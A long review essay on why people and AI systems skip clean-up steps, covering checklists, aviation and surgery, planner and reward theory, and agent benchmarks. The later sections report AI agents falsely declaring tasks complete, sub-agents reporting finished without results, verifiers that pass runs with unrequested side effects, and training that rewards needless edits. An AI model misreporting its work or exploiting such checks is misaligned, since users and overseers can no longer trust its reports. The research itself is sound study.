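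Medicine has a more dangerous version of the forgotten card. To place a tube in a large vein, a doctor often passes a thin guidewire into the vein, slides the tube over the wire and then pulls the wire out. Occasionally the wire stays in the patient. By Reason's criteria, removing the wire is obviously a step at risk of being forgotten, because the tube is already where the doctor wanted it, the wire may be completely out of sight, and the doctor can stitch and dress the site without removing it. If the doctor's attention lapses earlier in the procedure and they let go of the wire's end, the wire can also slip into the vein and may leave nothing visible as a reminder.

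In *Preventing Retained Central Venous Catheter Guidewires*, Mariyaselvam and colleagues (2017) put the stitches and dressing in a locked pack that opens only with the used guidewire. A doctor who has left the wire in the patient can't open the pack, and so discovers the omission during the procedure. In their simulation, doctors with the locked pack were much more likely to discover a retained wire than those with ordinary equipment.

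Redesign has limits. Ratwani and Trafton point out that replacing one part of a cockpit or a nuclear control room can mean overhauling the whole system and retraining everyone who uses it. Even if the riskiest step is removed, tired or distracted people can still make errors on the others.

### Warnings at the right moment

When the last step has to stay, a designer can draw attention to it. Ament, however, concludes that training, visual cues and extra motivation are generally not effective in eliminating these slips, and so favours designing the risky steps out. In *Cue effectiveness in mitigating postcompletion errors in a routine procedural task*, Chung and Byrne (2008) had more success with flashing arrows that appeared just as the step fell due, while a plainer indicator did little. Ratwani and colleagues conclude that a cue must be blatantly obvious to work, but add that people find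 such cues annoying when they appear every time and may eventually stop noticing them.

They solved this by showing the arrow only to someone who was about to forget. They had 38 students fill orders for ships on a computer. After a message confirmed the order, students still had to click once more to complete the contract. They missed that click 2.6% of the time when nothing interrupted them and 51.3% of the time right after a 15-second interruption. An eye tracker recorded each *fixation*, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot. Students who were about to miss the click tended to look around more and were much less likely to look at the right button.

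Ratwani and Trafton (2009), in *Developing a Predictive Model of Postcompletion Errors*, give the resulting formula as

L = 0.12 − 0.001t + 0.63n − 5.7b

where t is the time in milliseconds since the user finished the previous step or returned from an interruption, n is the number of fixations in that time, and b is 1 if the user has looked at the right button and 0 if not. The probability of an error is 1/(1 + e^−L). For a user who has made eight fixations in two seconds without looking at the button, L is 3.16 and the probability is about 96%. If one of those fixations was on the button, L falls to −2.54 and the probability to about 7%.

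The system shows a red arrow when the probability passes 75%. This happens after more than four fixations if the user hasn't looked at the button, or after about 17 if the user has looked at it but not clicked.

The formula also worked on a task it was not built for. In the 2009 experiment, 36 students filled orders for shares and missed the last step 11.1% of the time in interrupted trials and 1.4% in uninterrupted ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one error and one correct action, the formula from the ship task gave the error the higher probability 96% of the time. A formula fitted to the new task did so 97% of the time.

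The accuracy is high partly because people normally look at a button before they click it, so nearly everyone who completed the last step will have looked at it by then. To be useful, the system must recognise the error early enough to stop it. Ratwani and Trafton built a live version to test this, and in 2011 they reported that it predicted errors and prevented them.

False alarms are also a problem when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1.4%, a thousand orders contain 14 errors and 986 correct actions. If the system showed the arrow for only 5% of the correct actions, it would produce about 49 unnecessary arrows, more than three for every error it could prevent. The method is therefore best suited to moments when errors are known to be more likely, such as just after an interruption.

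People may also come to depend on a warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* studied how 120 participants used computer alerts about drug prescriptions. Participants failed to deal with a problem in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% when the alert system was running but gave no alert for the problem. Failing to notice a dangerous prescription is different from forgetting a last step, but the same risk applies. A cook who relies on an alarm as a reminder to turn off the stove may be worse off when the alarm fails than a cook who never had one.

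### Checklists in the cockpit

Everyone who uses a checklist checks the same steps every time, so nobody needs to predict who will forget. Airlines depend heavily on checklists, and *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* cites aviation as a prime example of their success. Accidents in which checklists failed show their limits.

Dismukes's *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings* describes the crash of Delta Flight 1141 at Dallas-Fort Worth on 31 August 1988. While waiting to take off, the crew had shut down one engine to save fuel. They had restarted it and begun their checklists when a controller unexpectedly sent them ahead of the other aircraft, then cleared them for take-off thirty seconds later. The flight engineer read out the item on the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. The first officer quickly gave the standard answer, "Fifteen,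 fifteen, green light", meaning that they were set. But the crew had forgotten to set them, and the system that should have warned them had a mechanical fault. The aircraft stalled just after leaving the runway, and 14 people died.

Setting the flaps is a preparation step rather than a restoration step, but the accident is still relevant to clean-up. It shows that a person asked about a forgotten step can give the expected answer even when it is false. A likely explanation, from Reason (2008), is that people doing well-practised tasks sometimes accept a rough match to what they expect to see. The first officer had presumably given that answer many times when it was true.

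Dismukes counts 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which crew error played a part. In five of them, a pilot's omission of a routine step was central, and neither the other pilot nor the associated checklist caught it. These accidents don't show that checklists usually fail, because a forgotten step that a checklist catches rarely leads to an accident and so rarely appears in accident reports.

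Putting a step off is risky, as the tea scores suggested, because the usual prompt can pass before the step is done. The flaps are again an example. At some airlines, the captain normally calls for them straight after the checklist that follows engine start, and finishing that checklist acts as the prompt. If there is slush on the taxiway, the crew may wait until the end of the taxi to keep it off the flaps. They then have to remember the step without the prompt, during the busiest minutes before take-off. A prompt can also disappear without anyone deciding to postpone the step. One experienced airline captain usually lowered the wheels of his private aircraft when the runway passed under his wing. One day he flew straight in, so the runway never passed under the wing, and he landed with the wheels up.

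Crews can forget the checklist itself. Dismukes reports accidents in which distracted or overloaded crews failed to begin a checklist or to return to it after an interruption. The surgeons who analysed the hand operation also counted completing the final checklist among the subtasks that could go wrong. A checklist at the end of a job can be forgotten in much the same way as the steps it is supposed to protect.

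Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi describe an airline whose older procedures had the first officer run through one checklist silently from memory and then announce that it was complete. The captain heard only the word "complete" and could not tell from it whether the first officer had missed an item. Loukopoulos and colleagues argue that the key to reducing omissions is to give pilots fewer things to do at once or remember for later.

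### Checklists in the operating theatre

In surgery, the results for checklists depend heavily on what researchers measure. Memory Key's *Forgetting Intentions* reports a simulation of life-threatening emergencies in which surgical teams missed 23% of critical steps without a checklist and 6% with one. The simulation measured omissions directly, and the teams had good reason to consult the list because they were handling a rare crisis rather than routine work.

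The evidence from ordinary operations is less consistent. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) followed patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization's checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period.

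| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 8 hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither of the changes in Ontario was statistically significant. One possible reason is that Ontario's patients were already doing better, which left less room for improvement. The eight hospitals had also volunteered for a research project and trained their staff for it. The project had no comparison group, so some of their gain may have come from the extra attention. Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist as policy and reported using it in nearly all operations, but Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, suggested in an editorial on the study that many teams had probably not really used it.

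Both studies provide little evidence about forgotten last steps. The checklist's final part asks the team to confirm the count of instruments, sponges and needles, which guards against leaving one inside the patient, but this happens too rarely to affect overall death rates much. The earlier parts cover matters such as the patient's identity and antibiotics. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* credits the checklist with getting the team to communicate. If that is how it saves lives, it could do so without making anyone better at remembering last steps.

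### When people only tick the box

In both the cockpit and the operating theatre, a tick on the checklist records only that someone gave an answer. They might have given the same answer even if the flaps were not set or a sponge was missing. This is most likely when the person can answer from habit, is in a hurry, and is the only one checking. An AI agent would have the same weakness if it were allowed to declare its own clean-up complete without inspecting anything.

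A checklist item works better if it requires the person to look. "Stove off?" is easy to answer yes to without checking, while "What position is the knob in?" is harder. But people can still give a specific answer without checking, as happened with "Fifteen, fifteen, green light." A second person who reads the instrument independently gives more protection, as does a forcing function, which responds to the position of the card or the guidewire, not to what anyone says about it.

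Some people deliberately skip a step and tick the box anyway. Love and colleagues collected 85 cases of omission from interviews with 59 people in construction, mining, and oil and gas. They classed 51 (60%) as violations, meaning that someone had knowingly departed from the procedure, and 27 as slips or lapses. The classification relies on what interviewees chose to tell. People working on large projects also have more reasons to cut corners than people using a photocopier, and low fees and tight schedules were common reasons in these cases. In one case, a firm held its design review but didn't examine whether the mechanical design fitted the structure of the building. A reminder wouldn't have helped, because the engineers remembered the review but carried it out in name only.

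## Why does an explicit goal lead a planner to skip the clean-up?

A planning program can leave a stove on because turning it off isn't part of the most efficient way to reach its goal. This can happen even when the program has perfect memory and unlimited time, whereas people leave a stove on because they forget it or cut a corner.

### Facts, actions and goals

*Classical planning* is the simplest form of automated planning. One of the first planners, STRIPS, dates from 1971 and worked out how a robot called Shakey should move between places and push objects around. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, define a planning problem by four things:

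- **Facts**, each of which is either true or false at any moment.
- **Actions**, each with preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can act) and effects (facts that the action makes true or false).
- **An initial state**, which gives the facts that are true at the start.
- **A goal**, which lists the facts that must be true at the end.

A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing all the goal facts. That state can also contain any other facts. The basic search procedure in these lecture notes checks whether the goal facts hold and returns the plan as soon as they do.

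In the notes' example, a person is inside a locked house without the keys, and the goal is to be outside with them. The plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave, so the house stays unlocked. Aiello and Georgievski list two acceptable final states, one with the door locked and one with it open, and both satisfy the goal. Their formal version also has a small slip, because it requires only that the person is inside before leaving. The shortest plan would therefore skip the unlocking too, and the person would walk out through a locked door. A planner uses only the written goal and preconditions, even when a missing one would be obvious to a person.

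### The deletion argument

Suppose every action has a cost, such as time or energy, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. A working plan can't be the lowest-cost one if it includes an action that has a positive cost and changes only facts that appear neither in the goal nor among the preconditions of a later action.

1. Delete the action. Everything before it happens exactly as it did.
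2. From then on, the world can differ from the original only in the facts that the deleted action changed.
3. No later action has those facts among its preconditions, so every later action is still possible and has the same effects.
4. None of those facts is in the goal, so the final state still satisfies it.
5. The shorter plan therefore works, and it is cheaper by the cost of the deleted action.

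An optimal plan contains no action that is unnecessary for reaching the goal. This rules out many restoration steps, because they reset something the task no longer needs.

Some restoration takes several actions that depend on each other. To put the milk away, a robot may have to open the fridge, put the milk in and close the door, and it can't skip the first step and still do the rest. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) illustrates this with toy blocks. The goal is to have block B on block A, but the plan first picks up C and stacks it on D. Deleting only one of those actions ruins the plan, because the arm either has no block to stack or is still holding one when it needs to pick up B. Deleting both leaves a shorter plan that works. Planning researchers call a plan *perfectly justified* if deleting any group of its actions would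 break it. The proof extends to groups of actions. If the remaining actions still reach the goal and the deleted group had a cost above zero, the original plan was not the lowest-cost one.

The argument doesn't cover the case where closing the cupboard carries no penalty. Plans with and without that step then score the same, and the planner may return either.

Salerno and colleagues also describe a way to trim plans by finding pairs of opposite actions. If no action between the two depends on the first, both can be removed. If a robot opens a cupboard, takes nothing out and closes it again, the opening and closing can both be cut. If it takes out a cup, the opening has to stay, but the closing can still be cut under the deletion argument.

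### Ten steps to a cup of tea

The earlier task analysis of making tea has ten working steps, from filling the kettle to carrying the cup to the table, and three restoration steps. Suppose each step counts as 1 and the goal is a cup of tea with milk on the table. If the goal didn't include milk, the planner would leave out the milk too. The full plan totals 13.

| Restoration step | Fact it changes | In the goal? | Does a later step need it? | Cost of the plan once it is gone |
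|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the cupboard | Cupboard open | No | No | 12 |
| Turn off the stove | Stove on | No | No | 11 |
| Put the milk back | Milk on the counter | No | No | 10 |

Three optional clean-up steps give eight versions of the plan. All eight produce the tea, and the one with the fewest steps leaves all three messes.

Doing a restoration step early, such as turning off the stove, helps a forgetful person but does not by itself help a planner, because the step adds one action to the plan whenever it happens. Moving the step earlier helps only if a later step then depends on it, as when a cash machine releases the money only after the customer takes the card.

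### The same argument with rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers often *discount* later rewards so that the agent prefers to succeed sooner. With a discount factor of 0.95, each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.95. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when the tea reaches the table, which also ends the episode (one attempt at the task).

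| What the agent does | When it serves the tea | Value of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the tea and leaves the mess | Step 10 | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599 |
| Tidies first, then serves the tea | Step 13 | 0.95¹³ = 0.513 |
| Serves the tea, intending to tidy afterwards | Step 10 | 0.599, and the episode ends before it can tidy |

Tidying before serving the tea loses 14% of the reward. Tidying afterwards earns nothing, and because each training episode ends when the tea is served, the agent can't learn what to do next. If the designer let the episode continue without further reward, the agent would still have no reason to prefer closing the cupboard to standing still.

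The 0.95 is an example, and any discount factor between 0 and 1 ranks the options in the same order. Without discounting, the tidy and untidy versions both earn 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over the other.

An agent can give tidiness some weight and still skip the tidying. Suppose the designer adds a bonus for a tidy kitchen, received when the tea arrives. A bonus of 0.1 raises the value of tidying first to 1.1 × 0.513 = 0.565, which is still less than the 0.599 for skipping it. The bonus has to exceed about 0.17 before the three tidying steps are worth taking.

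### When a planner does tidy up

The deletion argument does not apply to a restoration step if the goal or a later action needs that step's effect. The most direct way to ensure this is to include the tidy condition in the goal, which planning languages allow in several ways.

A robot may also tidy because the mess is in its way. A robot with one hand can't carry the cup while it is holding the milk, so it has to put the milk down. But leaving the milk on the nearest counter takes the least effort, so the robot frees its hand without putting the milk back where it belongs.

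A third possibility is that later tasks take place in the same kitchen. Most planners solve each task as if nothing will follow it. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, proposed choosing the final state s that minimises

C(s) + Σ P(τ) · V(τ, s)

where C(s) is the cost of completing the current task and ending in state s, P(τ) is the probability that the next task is τ, and V(τ, s) is the cost of doing that task from s. The sum covers every task the robot might receive next. In a simulated world of coloured blocks, this reduced the total cost of a series of tasks by 5%. Talukder, Arnob and Stein (2024), in *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments*, then reported savings of 5.38% in simulated homes and 31.5% in simulated restaurants. The home tasks only involved moving objects around, which left fewer ways for one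 task to make the next one harder.

Tidying up doesn't always help with later tasks. If the next request is for another cup of tea, an open cupboard and a lit stove each save the robot a step. Putting off the work can also save effort. Suppose washing a bowl takes 4 units of effort whenever the robot does it, and there is a 30% chance that the next task will need the bowl clean. Leaving it dirty for now reduces the expected effort from 4 units to 1.2. Unless the dirty bowl gets in the way, washing it early is worthwhile only if washing it later would take more effort.

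Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026), in *Courteous Anticipation*, created that situation with three simulated robots in a restaurant: a cook, a server and a cleaner. Only the cleaner can wash dishes, so if the cook or the server needs a clean bowl when there are none, it has to call the cleaner, which adds 100 seconds. The cleaner's task is to clear a table with a dirty bowl on it.

| Costs that the planner counts | What the cleaner does with the bowl | Average cost per task, all robots |
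|---|---|---|
| The current task | Leaves it dirty on a shared surface | 377 seconds |
| The current task and the acting robot's own next task | Leaves it dirty on a shared surface | 321 seconds |
| The current task and every robot's next task | Washes it and leaves it in the sink | 299 seconds |

Looking ahead made the robots more efficient overall, but the cleaner washed the bowl only when the planner also counted costs to the others. In a separate test where calling for help had no cost, counting those costs brought no benefit. Talukder and colleagues also gave the cleaner some spare time and no tasks of its own. When the planner counted the other robots' costs, the cleaner used this time to prepare the kitchen, and the average cost fell from 507 to 263 seconds. They point out that a robot planning only for itself would have stood idle.

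These planners had the probability of each future task, which a household robot may not have. They also reduced effort, which is only roughly the same as being tidy. With all three robots present, the best place by that measure for the clean bowl was the sink, though many householders would say it belonged in a cupboard.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot truck that leaks oil on every square it crosses on its way to a factory. A beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil. The truck can clean up to three squares, but if its goal is only to reach the factory, it drives straight there and cuts the animals off from all three places they might want to reach. Adding a penalty for blocked destinations to the same truck's objective favours a plan in which it stops to clean, leaving only one of the three places out of reach.

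### Why a better planner is no tidier

The planner can leave the stove lit even when it correctly predicts that the stove will still be lit at the end, so a reminder would add no information.

A planner's errors should also follow a different pattern from people's. Players of the doughnut game forgot the cleaning only some of the time, and more often just after an interruption. A planner that always finds the most efficient plan would skip a cleaning step that its goal didn't require every time, whether or not it was interrupted.

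The better a planner is at finding efficient plans, the more reliably it leaves this kind of mess. Fast planners often return any plan that works, and these plans can contain many pointless actions. Salerno and colleagues cite extreme cases in which 50% and 55% of the actions were redundant. Such a planner might close the cupboard by accident, but a better planner wouldn't, and a program that trimmed redundant actions from the plan would remove that step too. Perfect trimming is computationally hard, so real planners don't always reach the ideal described in the proof, but any improvement towards it removes more of the accidental tidying. Getting better at working out what the user wanted has a different effect, because it changes the goal the planner works from.

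Planning researchers could overlook the problem for a long time because they usually wrote both the goal and the description of the world. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) note in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that the two tended to match. If nobody expected the planner to deal with a stove, the description often didn't mention one. Klassen et al. expected the two to match less well as programs learned their descriptions from data and as untrained users gave goals in ordinary language and assumed the system would use common sense to fill in the rest.

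### Side effects and incomplete contracts

The best-known example in AI safety is a robot that breaks a vase while moving a box, from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. The vase robot gains by taking a destructive shortcut and the tea robot by skipping a step, but neither objective gives any weight to the result. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. They suggested that designers who write "perform task X" usually mean something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

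"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives reason to expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want. If a cupboard is closed, for example, somebody probably closed it on purpose. The paper sets out research problems using imagined robots, so it is better evidence of how the field came to frame the issue than of how any present system behaves.

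Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that gaps in a reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for the same reasons as gaps in contracts. Leaving a gap and filling it later can even be sensible, as when a user tries the robot once and then asks it to turn off the stove as well.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on an economic result about jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. A strong reward for the measured part draws effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. Similarly, fetching coffee involves several tasks, including not harming anyone in the break room, even though it looks like one. Sometimes the best response is to weaken the reward for the easily measured part.

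The discount factor shows how this might work for the tea robot, because discounting rewards speed. At 0.95, the bonus for a tidy kitchen has to exceed about 0.17 for the robot to clean up. At 0.99, which rewards speed less, the bonus has to exceed only about 0.03. Weakening the reward for speed doesn't make the robot tidy by itself, but it means a much smaller bonus for tidiness is enough.

### Do language models fit the argument?

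The deletion argument is a poor description of how language models choose their next action. A language model doesn't search for the plan with the fewest steps, and nobody gives it a complete list of goal facts. It has also learned from a great deal of text in which people turn off stoves. *Termination Lag* found that coding agents keep working long after they have produced a correct patch. A planner that minimised its steps would stop once the patch was correct.

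This explanation applies better to how developers train agents. A common method is reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result and gives a reward if it passes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested two sets of such checks, AppWorld's for simulated everyday apps and WorkArena's for business software, by introducing errors by hand into correct runs and recording whether the checks caught them. AppWorld's checks rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. But in a task about asking colleagues to pay their share of a dinner, they passed a run that sent one of the requests twice. WorkArena's check for forms, when used once after submission, passed all 36 runs that had filled in a field nobody asked for.

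Abrich designed the errors after reading the code of the checks, so the results show that the gaps exist but provide little evidence of how often agents cause such errors. However, in one of the study's real agent runs, the agent passed after adding the right songs to a queue and also starting to play music, which it hadn't been asked to do.

The indifference carries over from planners to this kind of training. If a check covers only the requested changes, tidy and untidy runs get the same reward, so training can't teach the model to prefer the tidy ones. The pressure to skip restoration steps carries over only partly. Abrich notes that the reward neither corrects nor encourages duplicate requests. If the reward depends only on the final result, a run of 13 steps gets the same reward as a run of 10, which is the tie the tea robot faced without discounting. Discounting, a penalty for long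 runs or a tight step limit would bring the pressure back. The risk of an accident might too, since deleting the wrong file while tidying can turn a pass into a failure.

When the reward doesn't depend on tidying, the model's existing habits may decide whether it tidies, and training can change those habits unintentionally. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to fix bugs and rewarded it only for passing tests. During training, the average size of its edits grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. The share of bug-free programs it left alone fell from 30.8% to 20.5%. On new problems, edit size changed less consistently across the three models they trained, and the two smaller ones changed slightly fewer lines than before training. But in all three, a smaller share of the changed lines was necessary. Unnecessary edits differ from leftovers, but the tests that determine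 the reward can pass despite either.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) suggests that developers could shape the reward to favour smaller patches. Zhan and colleagues found that an existing method of doing this reduced the edits but slightly lowered the pass rate. They instead added a score based on how many faults the model fixes and how many of its changed lines were needed to fix them. With this reward, the smallest model changed 3.0 lines per task instead of 13.8 and passed 55.3% of the test tasks instead of 55.1%. The score measures only the code changes, so an agent that fixed the bug with a perfect three-line edit but left a web server running would still get the full score.

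## Do AI agents forget to clean up, or do they not know they should?

The person at the photocopier usually knew about the last step. It is harder to tell what an AI agent knew when it leaves a mess, because two different failures can leave the stove on. A language model that can state the rule about stoves may not recognise that it applies to the current job, or it may recognise this at the start and lose track of it along the way.

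The most direct test is to give agents the same job with and without an instruction to clean up. An agent that cleans up only when told to did not see it as part of the job, while one that leaves a mess even when told to clean up either skipped the step or failed at it. Most tests of agents use only one of these conditions, so much of the evidence is indirect. It includes examples of both problems, but more of it suggests that agents did not realise they should clean up.

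### Jobs that may not have mentioned the clean-up

The widest gap between repairing and tidying comes from InfraBench, the test of repair jobs on computer infrastructure. Gao and colleagues had each of 18 agent-model combinations attempt each of the 12 jobs three times, then sorted the checks on the results into three groups.

| What the checks cover | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system works again | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
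| Whether the repair survives a restart | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Whether anything remains to clean up | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The three groups cover different mixes of jobs, so the table doesn't show the same repairs getting worse from row to row. The clean-up figure also comes from only two jobs, and 432 of its 486 checks are from one of them, a job scheduler whose settings had drifted. Agents passed 188 of those 432 checks, or 44%. On the other job, the data-sharing service with the marker for an open incident, they passed one of 54. If the two jobs counted equally, the clean-up rate would be about 23%.

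Whether these agents ignored a request or never received one depends on the wording of their instructions. Every job came with an instruction for the agent and grading criteria it could not see. Gao and colleagues have published task files on Hugging Face for five of the 12 jobs and a practice exercise, but not for either of the jobs with clean-up checks. The paper's summary of the data-sharing job includes closing the incident, but that summary is for readers, and the agents' instruction may have left that step out. If the instruction included it, agents dropped an explicit request 53 times; otherwise, they failed to guess a convention of the computing centre where the real incident took place.

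The pattern of failures on that job points weakly towards ignorance. Seventeen of the 18 combinations never closed the incident. The exception, Grok 4.5 running in Cursor's command-line tool, closed it in one of three attempts. The doughnut-machine study excluded players who missed the last step on every trial, and the same rule would exclude almost all of these agents. The agents were not failing at the whole job, since other strong attempts passed 14 of its 15 checks and missed only the marker.

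The scheduler's 44% is harder to interpret because it pools the clean-up steps. Agents may have performed each step a little under half the time, which would suggest that they sometimes forgot. Or nearly every agent may have performed some of the steps and almost none the others, which would suggest that they didn't know the others were needed.

There is no such doubt about the instructions in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's study, because they designed their simulated phone scenarios around things that users don't mention. Some of these are steps to restore an earlier setting. In one scenario, a user who is playing ocean sounds asks for help reducing distractions while reading. Agents turned the sounds off and never turned them back on. Agents failed to restore the earlier setting in 58% of the scenarios that involved a temporary change, a pattern that appeared in seven models. In 64% of requests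 with a time limit, across ten models, they made no plan to reverse the change.

These rates come from cases chosen for their difficulty. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and for this analysis they focused on runs that met some requirements and missed others. The same agents would probably do better on ordinary requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also point out that leaving the sounds off is correct if the user only asks to turn them off. The agent has to infer from "while I read" that the user will want them back on, so it seems to misunderstand the request rather than forget it.

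The phone scenarios also show two ways in which an agent's situation differs from a forgetful person's. First, agents rarely checked the existing settings before changing them, and an agent that never read a setting may not know what to restore it to. Second, an agent may have stopped running by the time a change should be reversed. In another scenario, a user wants less on-screen motion for a video-editing session that, according to the calendar, ends in two hours. The agent declares the task complete and stops before then, so it could reverse the change only by scheduling the reversal in advance.

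### Steps that agents had been able to read about

Agents also leave out things that the user did ask for. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng et al., 2026) tested five agent systems on tasks that span phones, computers and a simulated smart home. A user might want a note on one phone, a file on a computer and a scheduled change to a household appliance, and the task counts as done only if all three are right. The best system completed 12.5% of the tasks. In 58.3% of the failed runs, the agent declared the task complete when it wasn't, and in the rest it ran out of steps or time. GPT-5.5 made false declarations most often, in three-quarters of its failed runs, or about two-thirds of all its runs.

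Simple omissions account for a minority of the false declarations. In 45.1% of them, the main problem was a result with the wrong content or settings, and in 25.7% the agent had worked on every device but left conditions unmet on at least two. The remaining 29% or so includes omitted steps, results in the wrong place, and results that the agent never confirmed it had saved. In a typical omission, the agent finished the main spreadsheet but never sent the text message that the user also wanted. Li and colleagues think that such a step either never entered the agent's plan reliably or disappeared from it during a long run. Their classification puts both cases in one category, so it can't be used to tell how often agents forget a step they had planned.

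Dividing the work between several agents doesn't prevent omissions. One of the five systems, UFO³, has a planner that hands subtasks to a separate agent for each device. Omitted steps accounted for 20.4% of its false declarations, a much larger share than in the other four systems. Sometimes the planner never created a subtask for something the user wanted. At other times, a device agent reported that it had not produced a result but still signaled that it had finished, and the planner counted the subtask as done.

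DevicesWorld shows that agents can drop a step they have read about, but not that they drop restoration steps in particular, because an unsent message is an unfinished task rather than a leftover. It couldn't show this, since after each run its own software removes whatever the agent has left behind.

Some agents in a survival game skipped a small step described in the game's guide. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 agent systems into a shared game world for seven hours, each controlling a character that finds food, makes tools, fights and builds. A complete shelter has 37 pieces, and a lock for its door takes two units of wood and one of stone. The guide explains the shelter and the lock on the same page. Nine systems began a shelter, five placed all 37 pieces, and three of those five added the lock. The other two, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, went straight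 on to other activities.

Lin and colleagues suspect that the progress counter misled the agents. It climbed to 37 out of 37 over hundreds of gathering and hauling actions, and the lock had no counter of its own, so an agent relying on the number would have thought the shelter was finished. This is plausible, and the counter resembles the screen in the doughnut experiments that made the job look finished. But all five shelters come from a single run of the game, and three out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Nobody had told the agents to lock their doors, and the two systems may have remembered the lock and seen no use for it, though it required so little that leaving it out on purpose would have been odd. The lock is also a finishing step, like the one on the carpenter's new front door, because the shelter had never had a lock before.

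An experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) comes closer to testing a restoration step that agents knew about. Agents had to move log files into an archive and make sure that a report file was locked at the end. In 77 to 79% of runs, the report was unlocked at some point, either from the start or after a change to its lock, so the agent had to lock it before finishing. Agents based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, completed the task in 44% of runs when they acted without reasoning first. Agents that reasoned first completed it more often. Both groups were given the same goal, so the difference can't be due to one group not being told about the lock. Failure to lock the report may not explain the whole difference, however, because some of the agents that didn't reason also locked log files, which made those files impossible to archive.

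### The same chore with and without the rule

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the comparison that would separate forgetting from not knowing. Agents built on models that take images as well as text carried out 161 simulated household tasks containing 388 safety risks. Each risk is created by a particular action, and has a condition that must be met either before or after that action. For example, the agent has to wipe the stains off a plate before putting an apple on it, and has to turn off the stove at some point after turning it on. About three-quarters of the conditions are "after" conditions, and an agent that never turns on the stove never triggers the one about turning it off.

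Lu and colleagues ran each model with a general reminder to consider possible hazards, and again with the task's exact conditions spelled out. The table shows the percentage of triggered conditions that five of the larger models met.

| Model | "Before", general reminder | "Before", spelled out | "After", general reminder | "After", spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 90.0 |
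| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3 | 100.0 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.5 | 91.2 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.9 | 87.9 | 66.2 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 19.4 | 89.8 | 53.2 | 80.0 |

Across both types of condition, GPT-4o met 61.5% with the general reminder and 91.2% with the conditions spelled out. Lu and colleagues conclude that capable agents can follow safety rules but fail to recognise the risks on their own. The "before" columns strongly support this, since replacing the general reminder with the exact conditions cut the share of those conditions that GPT-4o missed from 83% to 6%.

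Results in the "after" columns, which cover restoration steps such as turning off the stove, are more mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL improved by more than 20 points when the conditions were stated explicitly, so much of their failure came from not recognising that the step was needed. The other three models already met over 80% of these conditions with only the general reminder, so they had less room to improve. GPT-4o's failures fell from 18.5% to 10%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with the explicit conditions. Every model in the table still missed at least 10% of the "after" steps listed in its instructions.

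Ignorance of the rule can't explain those last failures, but forgetting may explain only some of them. The figures include runs where the agent failed its main task, so some agents presumably tried the step and failed, or got stuck before reaching it. Conditions also aren't exactly the same in the two settings, because an agent that plans differently triggers different risks.

In every setting, IS-Bench gives agents some kind of reminder, so it can't show how often they would turn off the stove unprompted. It also covers only hazards, and an agent that is careful with a stove might still leave a cupboard open. The models it tested date from 2024 and 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. Even so, IS-Bench is the only one of these benchmarks that runs the same chores both with and without the clean-up stated.

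Asking agents to think about safety worked much less well than telling them the rule. In a third setting, Lu and colleagues had agents identify the hazards before planning around them. GPT-4o's score on "after" conditions hardly changed, at 79.4%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 81.3% to 53.8%. When told the conditions explicitly, it completed 76.3% of tasks.

This third setting also shows why asking an agent beforehand is an imperfect test of what it knows. When Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the hazards before it began work, it named only 53.3% of them, but it then met 69.1% of the conditions it triggered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 47.0% and met 74.0%. Some hazards become visible only once the agent opens a cupboard, and an agent may routinely turn off a stove without thinking of it as a hazard. An agent may therefore take a step that it didn't list.

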